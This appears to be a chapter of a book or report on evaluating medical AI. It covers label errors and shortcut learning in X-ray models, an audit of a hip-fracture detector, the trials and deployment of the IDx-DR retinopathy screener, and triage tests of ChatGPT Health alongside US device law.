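Even radiologists who label images directly can interpret the same word differently. Stanford radiologists marked upper-limb X-rays as "normal" or "abnormal" for the MURA collection, and many apparently took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. Oakden-Rayner found that the radiologists had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of worn joints. We should not expect a detector trained on these labels to find arthritis in the hand, even if it scores well on other MURA images.

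### Shortcuts: chest drains and beer

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A chest drain is a candidate because it is easy to see and appears in most images labelled pneumothorax. Like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis records, it is there only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a well-known type of detector trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one.

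The model was probably detecting drains, at least in part, but the labels were also less accurate for images without a drain. In Oakden-Rayner's re-reading, only 60% of the drain-free images labelled as pneumothorax actually showed one. If the model ranked the mislabelled 40% no better than chance, it could have an AUROC of 0.95 on the genuine cases and still score 0.77, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The 60% figure comes from only about ten images, so the 0.95 is a possibility, not a corrected score. Whichever explanation is right, the overall score of 0.87 gives a hospital no good reason to trust the detector with untreated patients.

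A more direct test changes only the image. *RoentMod* presents a model that synthetically alters chest X-rays to expose and correct shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* covers parts of the image. If a detector still performs well when the relevant anatomy is hidden, it must be using something else. This test gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the scores showed no sign of one in eye photographs. A model may also rely on the wrong feature within the right part of the image, and a map of the regions it used cannot rule this out.

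Models can learn shortcuts even when their training labels are correct. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained models on more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The models predicted whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans, though a knee contains no trace of either. Nothing suggests that the dietary records were wrong.

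Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the models' predictions about beer drinking to cues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinical site. If people at one site drink less beer than people at another, and the two sites use different machines, a model that can distinguish the machines can predict with better-than-chance accuracy who abstains. Removing such cues barely helped because the models used others, and they could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Dartmouth Health calls the accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the misuse of language about AI, calls it moderate. Any accuracy clearly above chance is enough to show that a model's success at predicting a disease from an image is not evidence that the disease is visible in the image.

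The problem may spread as developers build on large pre-trained image models. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, warns that one shortcut in such a model can carry over to several tasks the model is later used for.

### How a good average hides a failing subgroup

Suppose 80 of 100 patients with pneumothorax have a drain, and a detector flags 76 of these 80 and 8 of the 20 without one. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but its sensitivity is 40% among the untreated patients, the only ones for whom an alert could change much.

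Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification. One label covers several distinct kinds of case, nobody has recorded which is which, and the most common kind dominates the score. Serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones, so the group the model fails on may well be the one that matters most. More test images from the same source would make the 84% more precise, but they would not reveal the 40% unless someone labelled which images show drains.

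### Curating a set of images

The developer starts with a written definition of the finding, taken from clinical criteria where they exist. CheXpert used the glossary of the Fleischner Society, an international body for chest imaging, wherever it applied. For a disease that an X-ray cannot confirm or rule out, the developer also needs later scans, surgical records or laboratory results. Collecting them takes months of follow-up and excludes patients who never return. Even with a clear definition, a model given only the image cannot apply criteria that depend on other information, as it would need to if the criteria for pneumonia included a fever.

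Two or more radiologists should then read each image independently, and another should settle their disagreements. At one minute per image, two readers would need about 3,700 hours in total to read all of ChestX-ray14, roughly two years of full-time work for one person, plus time to settle disagreements. A more realistic plan is to have experts read the whole test set and a sample of the training set. Some errors would remain in the training labels, but the test could expose them.

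Compromises that take less work have weaknesses. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two radiologists re-read 565 images, and the original label counted as a third reader. Under a majority vote, the original label decides every case on which the radiologists disagree. Voting also doesn't help when all the readers lack the same information. *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) describes more than 160,000 images for which physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a trained network labelled the rest. This improves the reading of the reports but doesn't correct errors in them.

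The test set also needs labels for subgroups, such as images with and without a drain, or subtle and obvious fractures. A specialist has to list the subgroups in advance, and someone has to mark them on every test image. The list will leave out any subgroup the specialist didn't foresee, and a new treatment or device can make it out of date.

All images of a patient must go into either the training set or the test set. In ChestX-ray14, the 43% of patients with more than one image account for 84% of the collection, and 18 patients have more than 100 images each. Many repeat images are probably daily X-rays from intensive care that hardly change. If Monday's image is in the training set and Tuesday's is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Splitting by patient takes almost no work if the identifiers are available. The developer should also keep at least one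 hospital out of training, which means giving up data and persuading another institution to share its own. Testing at a separate hospital can reveal that a model relies on the first hospital's equipment, but not that it relies on chest drains, because every hospital uses them.

Finally, the developer should document all of this in a datasheet that states where the images came from, how they were selected, who labelled them and by what rules. The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus on health data, emphasize who is represented in a dataset and who is missing. The people who built a collection can document it much more easily than anyone else can reconstruct that information later. Oakden-Rayner makes this argument about ChestX-ray14, whose documentation told users to expect label accuracy above 90%. A datasheet doesn't fix problems in the data, though, and it helps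 only those who read it.

### Auditing a hip-fracture detector

An audit is a search for the errors that nobody predicted and that remain even after careful curation. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted a general method for auditing software to medical AI. The audit is designed to find the worst mistake a system could make, whereas an ordinary evaluation measures how well it performs. The worked example is a hip fracture detector from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, which Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested in detail in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*.

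The detector was a good candidate because its developers had done much of the curation well. They trained it on 45,786 images of single hips and kept the test patients separate. For the test set, they used reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up, to establish whether there was a fracture. Surgeons had treated 91% of the fractures, so the reference standard was much stronger than labels mined from reports.

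On 200 hips with fractures and 200 without, the detector had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and had one false positive, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No radiologist matched either figure. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists, because they saw no clinical information and the main analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as a positive answer. When the researchers also counted "likely fracture", the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985.

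**Mapping possible failures.** The auditors began with the intended use, which was to detect fractures near the top of the thigh bone on frontal X-rays of emergency patients, so that those patients reach a ward and surgery sooner. They then listed what could go wrong at each step of care and rated every failure from 1 to 4 for severity (4 meant possible injury or death) and for frequency (4 meant several times a day). Auditors normally also rate how easily staff would notice a failure, but most failures here would have been hard to notice, so that rating would not have distinguished between them. Auditors use the combined score to decide what to investigate first, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

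**Subgroup tests.** The detector did about as well for men as for women and slightly worse in patients over 80, as did the radiologists. It equalled or beat the radiologists on every type of fracture that a radiologist had defined in advance except subtle fractures, where its AUROC was 0.964 and theirs 0.982. There were only nine subtle fractures, too few for a conclusion. But the hidden-stratification study had examined the same detector on 643 fractures and found a sensitivity of 90% for the 38 subtle ones, against 98% overall. Together, the results suggest that the detector is weaker on the fractures for which a busy emergency doctor most needs help. The auditors could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because the hospital had no data on either.

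A radiologist reviewed all ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team went back through the 400 images and found six hips with Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head. The detector was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all the images. The 95% confidence interval for that 50% runs from about 12% to 88%. Even the lower end is well above 2.5%, but a pattern found by searching through errors will look stronger than it is.

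The detector also missed a fracture that a person would easily spot because the bone had moved far out of place. Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced its output tended to highlight the inner edge of the bone's neck, not the outer edge. In this patient, the broken pieces happened to form what could have looked like an intact inner curve. This is a plausible explanation for the miss, but it rests on one case and on heat maps, which have known faults.

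Liu and colleagues recommend stress-testing a system by deliberately altering its input or collecting cases likely to defeat it. They cite a COVID-19 detector that researchers misled with the left and right markers on chest X-rays and with the position of the patient's shoulders. The hip detector tests that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe did not include such alterations. The closest equivalent was a trial on 81 images from Stanford in California, 40 of them with fractures.

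At Stanford the AUROC was still 0.980, but with the alert threshold set in Adelaide, 0.62, sensitivity fell to 75% and the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Most fractures still scored higher than healthy hips, which kept the AUROC high, so a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would not have seen the problem. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back to 97%, and specificity then fell to 88%. They chose that threshold after seeing the results, so it may not work as well on new patients.

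**Limits on use.** The detector's software already recognises and excludes hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the hips in the Adelaide images. This gap in coverage is large, but it is declared. Because of the Stanford result, each new hospital has to set its own threshold, using its own confirmed fractures, before anyone relies on the output. For deformed bones, Liu and colleagues suggest further monitoring and, if the failure is confirmed, excluding such hips from the intended use. Exclusion works only if somebody spots the deformity before the detector runs, and it leaves these patients without any benefit the system brings.

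An exclusion based on three errors would be premature. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues respond to the objection about small numbers by saying that an audit is meant to discover possible failures, not to prove them. This is reasonable if a larger test follows. A few hundred X-rays of patients with Paget's disease would settle the question. The audit was also not independent, because some of the detector's developers took part in it, including the radiologist who defined the subgroups. A hospital can run its own audit without access to the code if the developer lets it submit test cases, but Liu and colleagues note that few clinicians have the necessary training.

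### Subgroups that nobody recorded

The auditors found the deformed hips because a radiologist looked at ten errors. Nobody can review every error from a chest X-ray system that makes thousands, so auditors usually compare scores by age, sex and other recorded details instead. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such an audit misses failures that come from the image signal itself, because hospitals seldom record differences in that signal.

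Software can group the test images by how the model represents them internally and then look for groups with many errors. In the hidden-stratification study, a simple version of this method was tried on the pneumothorax images, and 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. An auditor comparing the two groups would soon notice the drains. The same method separated almost nothing on the upper-limb X-rays.

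The 2026 spectral study gives a reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so images that differ only in how a machine produced them may end up in the same group. The Dartmouth models clearly kept much of that information, so this probably does not happen in every model. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the problem through training. Existing methods can improve a model's results in its worst-performing group, but most require developers to specify the groups, or at least a good approximation of them. The paper's method, CAPRA, is meant to identify the relevant groups when the records that would define them are incomplete or missing. A clinician still has to decide whether each group corresponds to anything that matters for patients.

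## Diabetic eye screening: a system confined to one question

IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, came onto the market with narrow limits on its use, whereas the auditors of the hip-fracture detector proposed limits after seeing its mistakes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR as the first AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine to give a result without a doctor reading the images. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that its maker, Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx), now sells it as LumineticsCore.

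In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to FDA (2018). A system that needs no eye specialist can screen patients during a visit to a family doctor.

### What the authorisation allows

According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, health care providers may use the system to "automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. They must use the Topcon NW400 camera. "Adults" means people aged 22 or older, according to Digital Diagnostics' product page, *LumineticsCore*. Staff take two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves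 the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision.

The system has three possible outputs, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists from a later FDA summary:

- more than mild retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional
- more than mild retinopathy not detected: rescreen in 12 months
- insufficient image quality

FDA advises against using the system for anyone who has persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The same advice applies to people previously diagnosed with macular oedema (swelling of the macula), severe or proliferative retinopathy, radiation retinopathy or a blocked retinal vein. Pregnant women should not have the test either, because retinopathy can progress very rapidly in pregnancy. Most of the people in these groups need to see an eye doctor whatever the photographs show.

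### A threshold taken from ophthalmology

Researchers grade retinopathy on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale. A positive result from the system indicates level 35 or higher, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) link that threshold to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's 2017 guidance, in which the advice changes at the same point.

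| Severity | The academy's advice | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None or mild (levels 10–20), no macular oedema | Follow up every year | Not detected; rescreen in 12 months |
| Moderate (levels 35–47), no macular oedema | Follow up more often | Detected; refer |
| Worse than moderate (level 53 or higher), or macular oedema | Evaluate immediately | Detected; refer |

The screening system's target is a grade that eye specialists already used, whereas Epic's first sepsis label came from billing. An outside reader can therefore check any single result against that grade. The match with clinical criteria is incomplete, because one positive output covers both patients who need closer follow-up and patients who need to be seen at once, and the eye doctor has to tell them apart.

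The software also detects the signs that a specialist would look for. Its developers trained separate detectors for signs such as small bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. This design is probably less likely to rely on shortcuts than one trained on a single label for each whole image, although it still could.

Other companies have since built systems to answer the same question. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of their own company's system, AEYE-DS, which has the same "more than mild" target. FDA cleared another system, iPredict-DR, in July 2026 under the regulation it had created for IDx-DR, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

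### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

For the reference standard, a certified photographer then widened each participant's pupils and took stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the system's images. The photographer also took an OCT scan, which measures retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's output. They therefore had more information than the system, whereas labels extracted from X-ray reports often contain less information than the image.

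The centre could grade 852 people, and the system could use the images of 819 of them (96%). Among those 819, the system detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87%. It gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%, or 91% after correcting for the researchers' deliberate recruitment of people with high blood sugar. Of its 238 positive results, 73% were correct.

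Abràmoff and colleagues say the sensitivity exceeded a goal of 85%. However, their statistical test was only for whether it was above 75%, and the confidence interval runs from 82% to 91%, so the true figure may be below 85%. The evidence on specificity is firmer because its whole confidence interval lies above the goal of 82.5%.

Most of the cases the system missed were mild. It detected every participant at level 43 or higher, and only one of the 25 people it missed had macular oedema visible in the reference photographs. The other 24 must have been at level 35, just over the threshold. FDA reasoned that because retinopathy progresses slowly, the next screening offers another chance to find it, provided the patient comes back.

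An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in an earlier laboratory test. The experts in that test judged the same photographs as the system, so disease not visible in them could not count as a miss. IDx paid for the 2017 trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the results until the data were final.

### From the waiting room to the referral

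Suppose a 58-year-old man with diabetes visits his family doctor. Staff first have to ask him about symptoms, past eye treatment and earlier diagnoses, because the software receives only the photographs. If he forgets to mention laser treatment, the system will analyse the photographs anyway.

The software then checks whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. In the trial, staff could make up to three attempts to get usable images, then widen the pupils with drops and make three more. About 65% of participants had usable images the first time, and 24% needed drops. If the last attempt fails, the system gives no result. According to the label, the clinic should then retest or refer the patient, since an eye that the camera cannot capture may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

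If the photographs pass, the patient gets one of the two answers without anyone having to approve it first. An eye doctor examines him before any treatment, so a false positive leads to an extra visit rather than an unnecessary operation. The only later check on a false negative is the next screening.

Changing any of these parts needs new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another study, at eight practices, that Digital Diagnostics funded when it wanted to use a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye.

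### Coverage, and error among answered cases

A system that may abstain needs two measures:

coverage = cases answered / all eligible cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

In the pivotal trial, the system gave an answer in 819 of 852 cases, a coverage of 96%. It missed 25 cases and raised 65 false alarms, so it was wrong in 90 of the 819 cases it answered, or 11%. A developer can often reduce the error rate by having the system reject more of the difficult images, so neither coverage nor the error rate is informative without the other.

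A small rise in sensitivity can mislead if it leaves out the people the system rejected. For the 2022 version, Digital Diagnostics replaced the image-quality check and reran the system on photographs from the 2017 trial. Final rejections rose from 31 to 41 out of 850, and sensitivity among answered cases rose from 87.4% to 87.7%. But the number of rejected people with disease also rose, from 5 to 8. When they are counted as missed, sensitivity falls from 85.2% to 84.2%. Both changes in sensitivity are small enough to be due to chance.

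In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease. The quality check rejects 80 people, 16 of whom have the disease. The system gives an answer for the remaining 920, a coverage of 92%, and detects 73 of the 84 diseased people among them.

| How the calculation treats the 80 rejected people | Diseased people found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 73 of 84 | 87% |
| Assumes a doctor examines all of them | 73 + 16 = 89 of 100 | 89% |
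| Assumes nobody examines them | 73 of 100 | 73% |

The software is the same in every row. If a doctor examines a share *f* of the rejected people and finds all the disease among them, overall sensitivity is (73 + 16*f*) / 100, so examining half of them gives 81%. Examining all of them also means 64 trips by people without the disease. To interpret a published sensitivity of 87%, readers therefore also need to know how many people were rejected, how many of those had the disease, and what happened to them.

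Sources differ on how many people were rejected in the pivotal trial and how many of them had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues report 10 of 33, FDA's 2018 summary gives 10 of 38, and the 2022 figures imply 5 of 31. Using Abràmoff and colleagues' count, sensitivity would be 83% if nobody examined the rejected people and 88% if doctors examined them all.

Missing results were also unevenly distributed. Of the 73 people whose results the researchers could not fully analyse, 48% had cloudy or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of the rest. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but comparing those two percentages alone gives a p-value of about 0.001. Roughly half of the 73 had a result from the system but no grade from the reading centre, so the software's quality check may not be the cause.

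### Rejected images in Thai clinics

Google's retinopathy system, a separate product, shows how rejection can affect a clinic. Google trained it on retinal photographs from the United States and India. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Before the clinics adopted the system, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that nurses' ability to assess the photographs varied, so the system had a real problem to solve.

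NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports many practical difficulties, including poor lighting, images that the system could not grade, slow internet connections and nurses who discouraged patients from taking part. Rejecting an image was safe only in the sense that the system gave no wrong answer. It could still send a patient to a specialist because the room was dark, and a nurse who expects that has a sensible reason to discourage patients. Those patients get no benefit from the system and do not appear in its accuracy figures.

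*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the rejections to training with high-quality laboratory images and argues that studying the clinics before deployment would have prevented them. An early visit would certainly have revealed the lighting, but the developer would still have had to decide how strict to make the quality check. Relaxing the check without also training on poorer photographs produces more answers and, in all likelihood, more wrong ones.

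According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the researchers changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed ungradable images before the clinic referred the patient. This uses specialists' time, but only on images the software could not grade.

In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. These are good results for working clinics, though the system was used with specialist review rather than autonomously.

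### What happens when a hospital drops the safeguards

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested IDx-DR on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The hospital accepted anyone with diabetes, including children and people with treated retinopathy, and used a second camera for some patients. Staff gave no eye drops and could not retake photographs after the system rejected them. The research was legitimate, but much of it fell outside the use the FDA had authorised.

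Only 63% of patients in the German study got a result. Staff could not obtain images from 11%, and the system rejected the images of another 26%. In the US trial, 63% also got a result at the first attempt, without drops, and retakes and drops then raised this to 96%. The German figure therefore reflects the steps around the software more than the software itself. The German researchers avoided drops because, in susceptible people, they can cause a rise in eye pressure that is dangerous when no ophthalmologist is at hand. A clinic that makes the same choice can expect to refer far more patients without a result.

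The patients without a result differed systematically from those with one. Their average age was over 60, compared with 46 for the others. The system gave a result to 32% of people with pupils under 3 mm. Staff failed to get a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye.

When the system gave a result, its grade matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54% of cases, was too severe in 41% and too mild in 5%. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overestimates as harmless to the patient, which is fair for one person, but unnecessary referrals also take up appointments that others need.

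Google's remedy of having specialists review rejected photographs would have helped little in this hospital, because ophthalmologists could read fewer than one in five of the image sets the system had rejected. Those readable sets made up about 5% of all available image sets.

Practice with the camera made a difference. One nurse failed to get images from 16% of patients and another from 3%. A medical student's rejection rate fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months, although the student photographed only 86 people. In US clinics that MDedge covered, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. A single training session may not be enough for staff who screen only occasionally.

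### After the referral

A correct positive result can protect a patient's sight only if the patient then sees an eye doctor. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study from India, found that only 9 of 64 referred patients (14%) were known to have followed the referral, and five of those nine went to facilities that had no eye services. Eleven others said they had not gone because of the harvest. The researchers contacted only 28 of the 64, so some of the rest may also have gone.

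Immediate results seem to help patients complete eye exams and attend follow-up appointments. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda with 275 patients who needed referral. Of those who heard the AI result at once, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader, though the evidence for this difference is not strong (p = 0.048). *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) summarises a US trial of young people in which everyone offered an autonomous AI exam at their diabetes visit completed it, while 22% of the control group completed a conventional eye exam. Among those with abnormal results, 64% went on to see an eye-care provider, compared with 22% of controls. The explanation given in both trials is the timing of the result, and a specialist who read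 photographs within minutes might achieve the same.

Attendance can also be poor when clinicians, rather than AI, read the photographs. In *Eye and Systemic Disease Management Changes After Teleophthalmology Screening in Primary Care* (2025), eye clinicians read them remotely and recommended an examination for 80 of 200 patients, and the records showed a visit for 35.

These rates matter more than a few points of sensitivity. In the worked example, the clinic refers 89 of the 100 diseased people if it refers everyone with a positive result or a rejected image. About 46 of them would reach a doctor at the attendance rate of Rwanda's faster group, 35 at the slower group's rate, and 12 at the Indian rate. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) notes that cost-effectiveness studies have had little real-world data on such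 follow-up.

### Eye diseases outside the question

A negative result means only that the system did not detect more than mild retinopathy. In the pivotal trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Six of them got a negative result, as did 13 of the 26 people with retinal changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that two of the six would have some form of glaucoma. That is a small number in a study of 819, but both people would have been advised to return in a year.

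An ophthalmologist's examination covers more than diabetic retinopathy. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), a single ophthalmologist recorded glaucoma risk factors involving the optic nerve or eye pressure in 24% of patients. These were not diagnoses of glaucoma, so the share with a missed disease would be much lower. In the US study, the clinicians who read photographs remotely also referred 12 of their 200 patients to glaucoma specialists.

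The software checks for diabetic retinopathy but not glaucoma, although the same photographs could be used for both. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that there is good evidence for the benefit of detecting retinopathy early but not, at present, for glaucoma or macular degeneration. Each added disease would also need its own threshold, reference standard and trial, and would add false alarms. These are good reasons for the narrow scope as long as patients get their other eye care elsewhere.

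The FDA label for Digital Diagnostics' system warns that it does not screen for glaucoma, and the agency says patients still need complete eye examinations at 40 and 60, and whenever they have symptoms. The company's own page also states that the test does not replace a full examination, but advertises that it closes a gap in HEDIS, a set of US measures of health care quality that includes the diabetic eye exam. Once the chart shows that exam as complete, staff have less reason to book a full one. A clinic can guard against this by recording the result as "retinopathy screening" and scheduling the full examination separately.

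## Health chatbots: intended use and the law

Unlike the retinopathy system, a chatbot accepts anything a person types, so its developer has to limit its use in other ways, often with a sentence in the terms of use. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and wellness apps and ask about them. OpenAI announced the product on January 7, 2026, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

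On the same page, OpenAI says that physicians helped shape how urgently the product encourages users to see a clinician. Judging that urgency is triage, which is hard to do without some idea of what is wrong. For example, whether a swollen calf after a long flight can wait until Monday depends on whether it might be a blood clot.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate health space. When the company opened the feature to US adults on July 23, it therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. By then more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, tells users to seek immediate professional help for urgent symptoms, but this helps only those who already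 know their symptoms are urgent.

### The triage test

Researchers led from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested ChatGPT Health's triage recommendations within days of its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They used 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with findings such as vital signs and laboratory results and one with only symptoms and history. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the scenario included a remark that might sway the answer, and whether it included an obstacle to getting care. This made 16 variants of each version and 960 answers in total.

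Three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels of urgency and then agreed on a final answer. Each case was backed by guidelines, such as the British guideline on sore throats. Half the cases had a single correct level, and ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent cases.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
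| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% that news reports concentrated on comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of the 33 answers that were not urgent enough, 28 concerned asthma. During peer review the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, 33 of 192 answers (17%) were not urgent enough. A reviewer objected that the 16 variants added little, because the differences between them had mostly not affected the answers.

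The five ketoacidosis errors are hard to excuse. All occurred in the version with laboratory results, which should have been easier. In one, ChatGPT Health described the pattern as most consistent with early or mild ketoacidosis but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It had recognised the disease and misapplied the rule for how soon to treat it.

The product's crisis banner, which directs users to a suicide helpline, also appeared inconsistently. In one scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included them.

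### OpenAI's reply and a later retest

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading about how the product performs in real situations. The company told Medical Economics that it had built the chatbot for conversations with follow-up questions. This objection is fair, because the researchers' prompt demanded a single letter from A to D, even if the system would normally have asked for more information. In the peer-review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were complete and well organised, so real users would probably get worse advice.

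*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the evaluation format mattered. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. On the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of answers to the original prompt. That figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed free answers, but was 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same rewritten messages.

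The 50% figure overstates the problem. Every answer counted in it told the patient to get care the same day, but the scale has no level for "today", so these answers were scored as "within 24–48 hours". Three-fifths of all the free answers also made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report, such as a glucose reading. A physician who reviewed a sample disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

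Given the retest, 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in an emergency. But the retest does not account for the ketoacidosis answers or the missing banners. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing with scripted conversations, in which the model can ask questions and receive prepared replies. This would address OpenAI's objection while keeping the control of a fixed test.

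Even that would leave out the patient's part in the conversation. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised study in which Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public written medical scenarios to work through with a chatbot. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without a chatbot.

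OpenAI has since reported much better results. Ashley Alexander, its vice-president for health products, said in July that its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid needless escalation 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Newer models may well have improved, but OpenAI ran these evaluations itself, and the results depend on which cases count as emergencies, which the physicians above disagreed about.

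### How intended use makes software a medical device

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. The same software can therefore be a device or not, depending on its intended use. The FDA can infer that use from labels, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A disclaimer is evidence of intended use, but other evidence can outweigh it.

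FDA's rule on intended use protects a company that merely knows that health care providers are using its authorised or exempt device for something else. Because the protection concerns such devices and their use by providers, it would not obviously help the maker of a chatbot for patients.

Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

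1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

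FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. Software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally failed the third condition. Alerts for time-critical illnesses such as sepsis generally failed it too, partly because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias.

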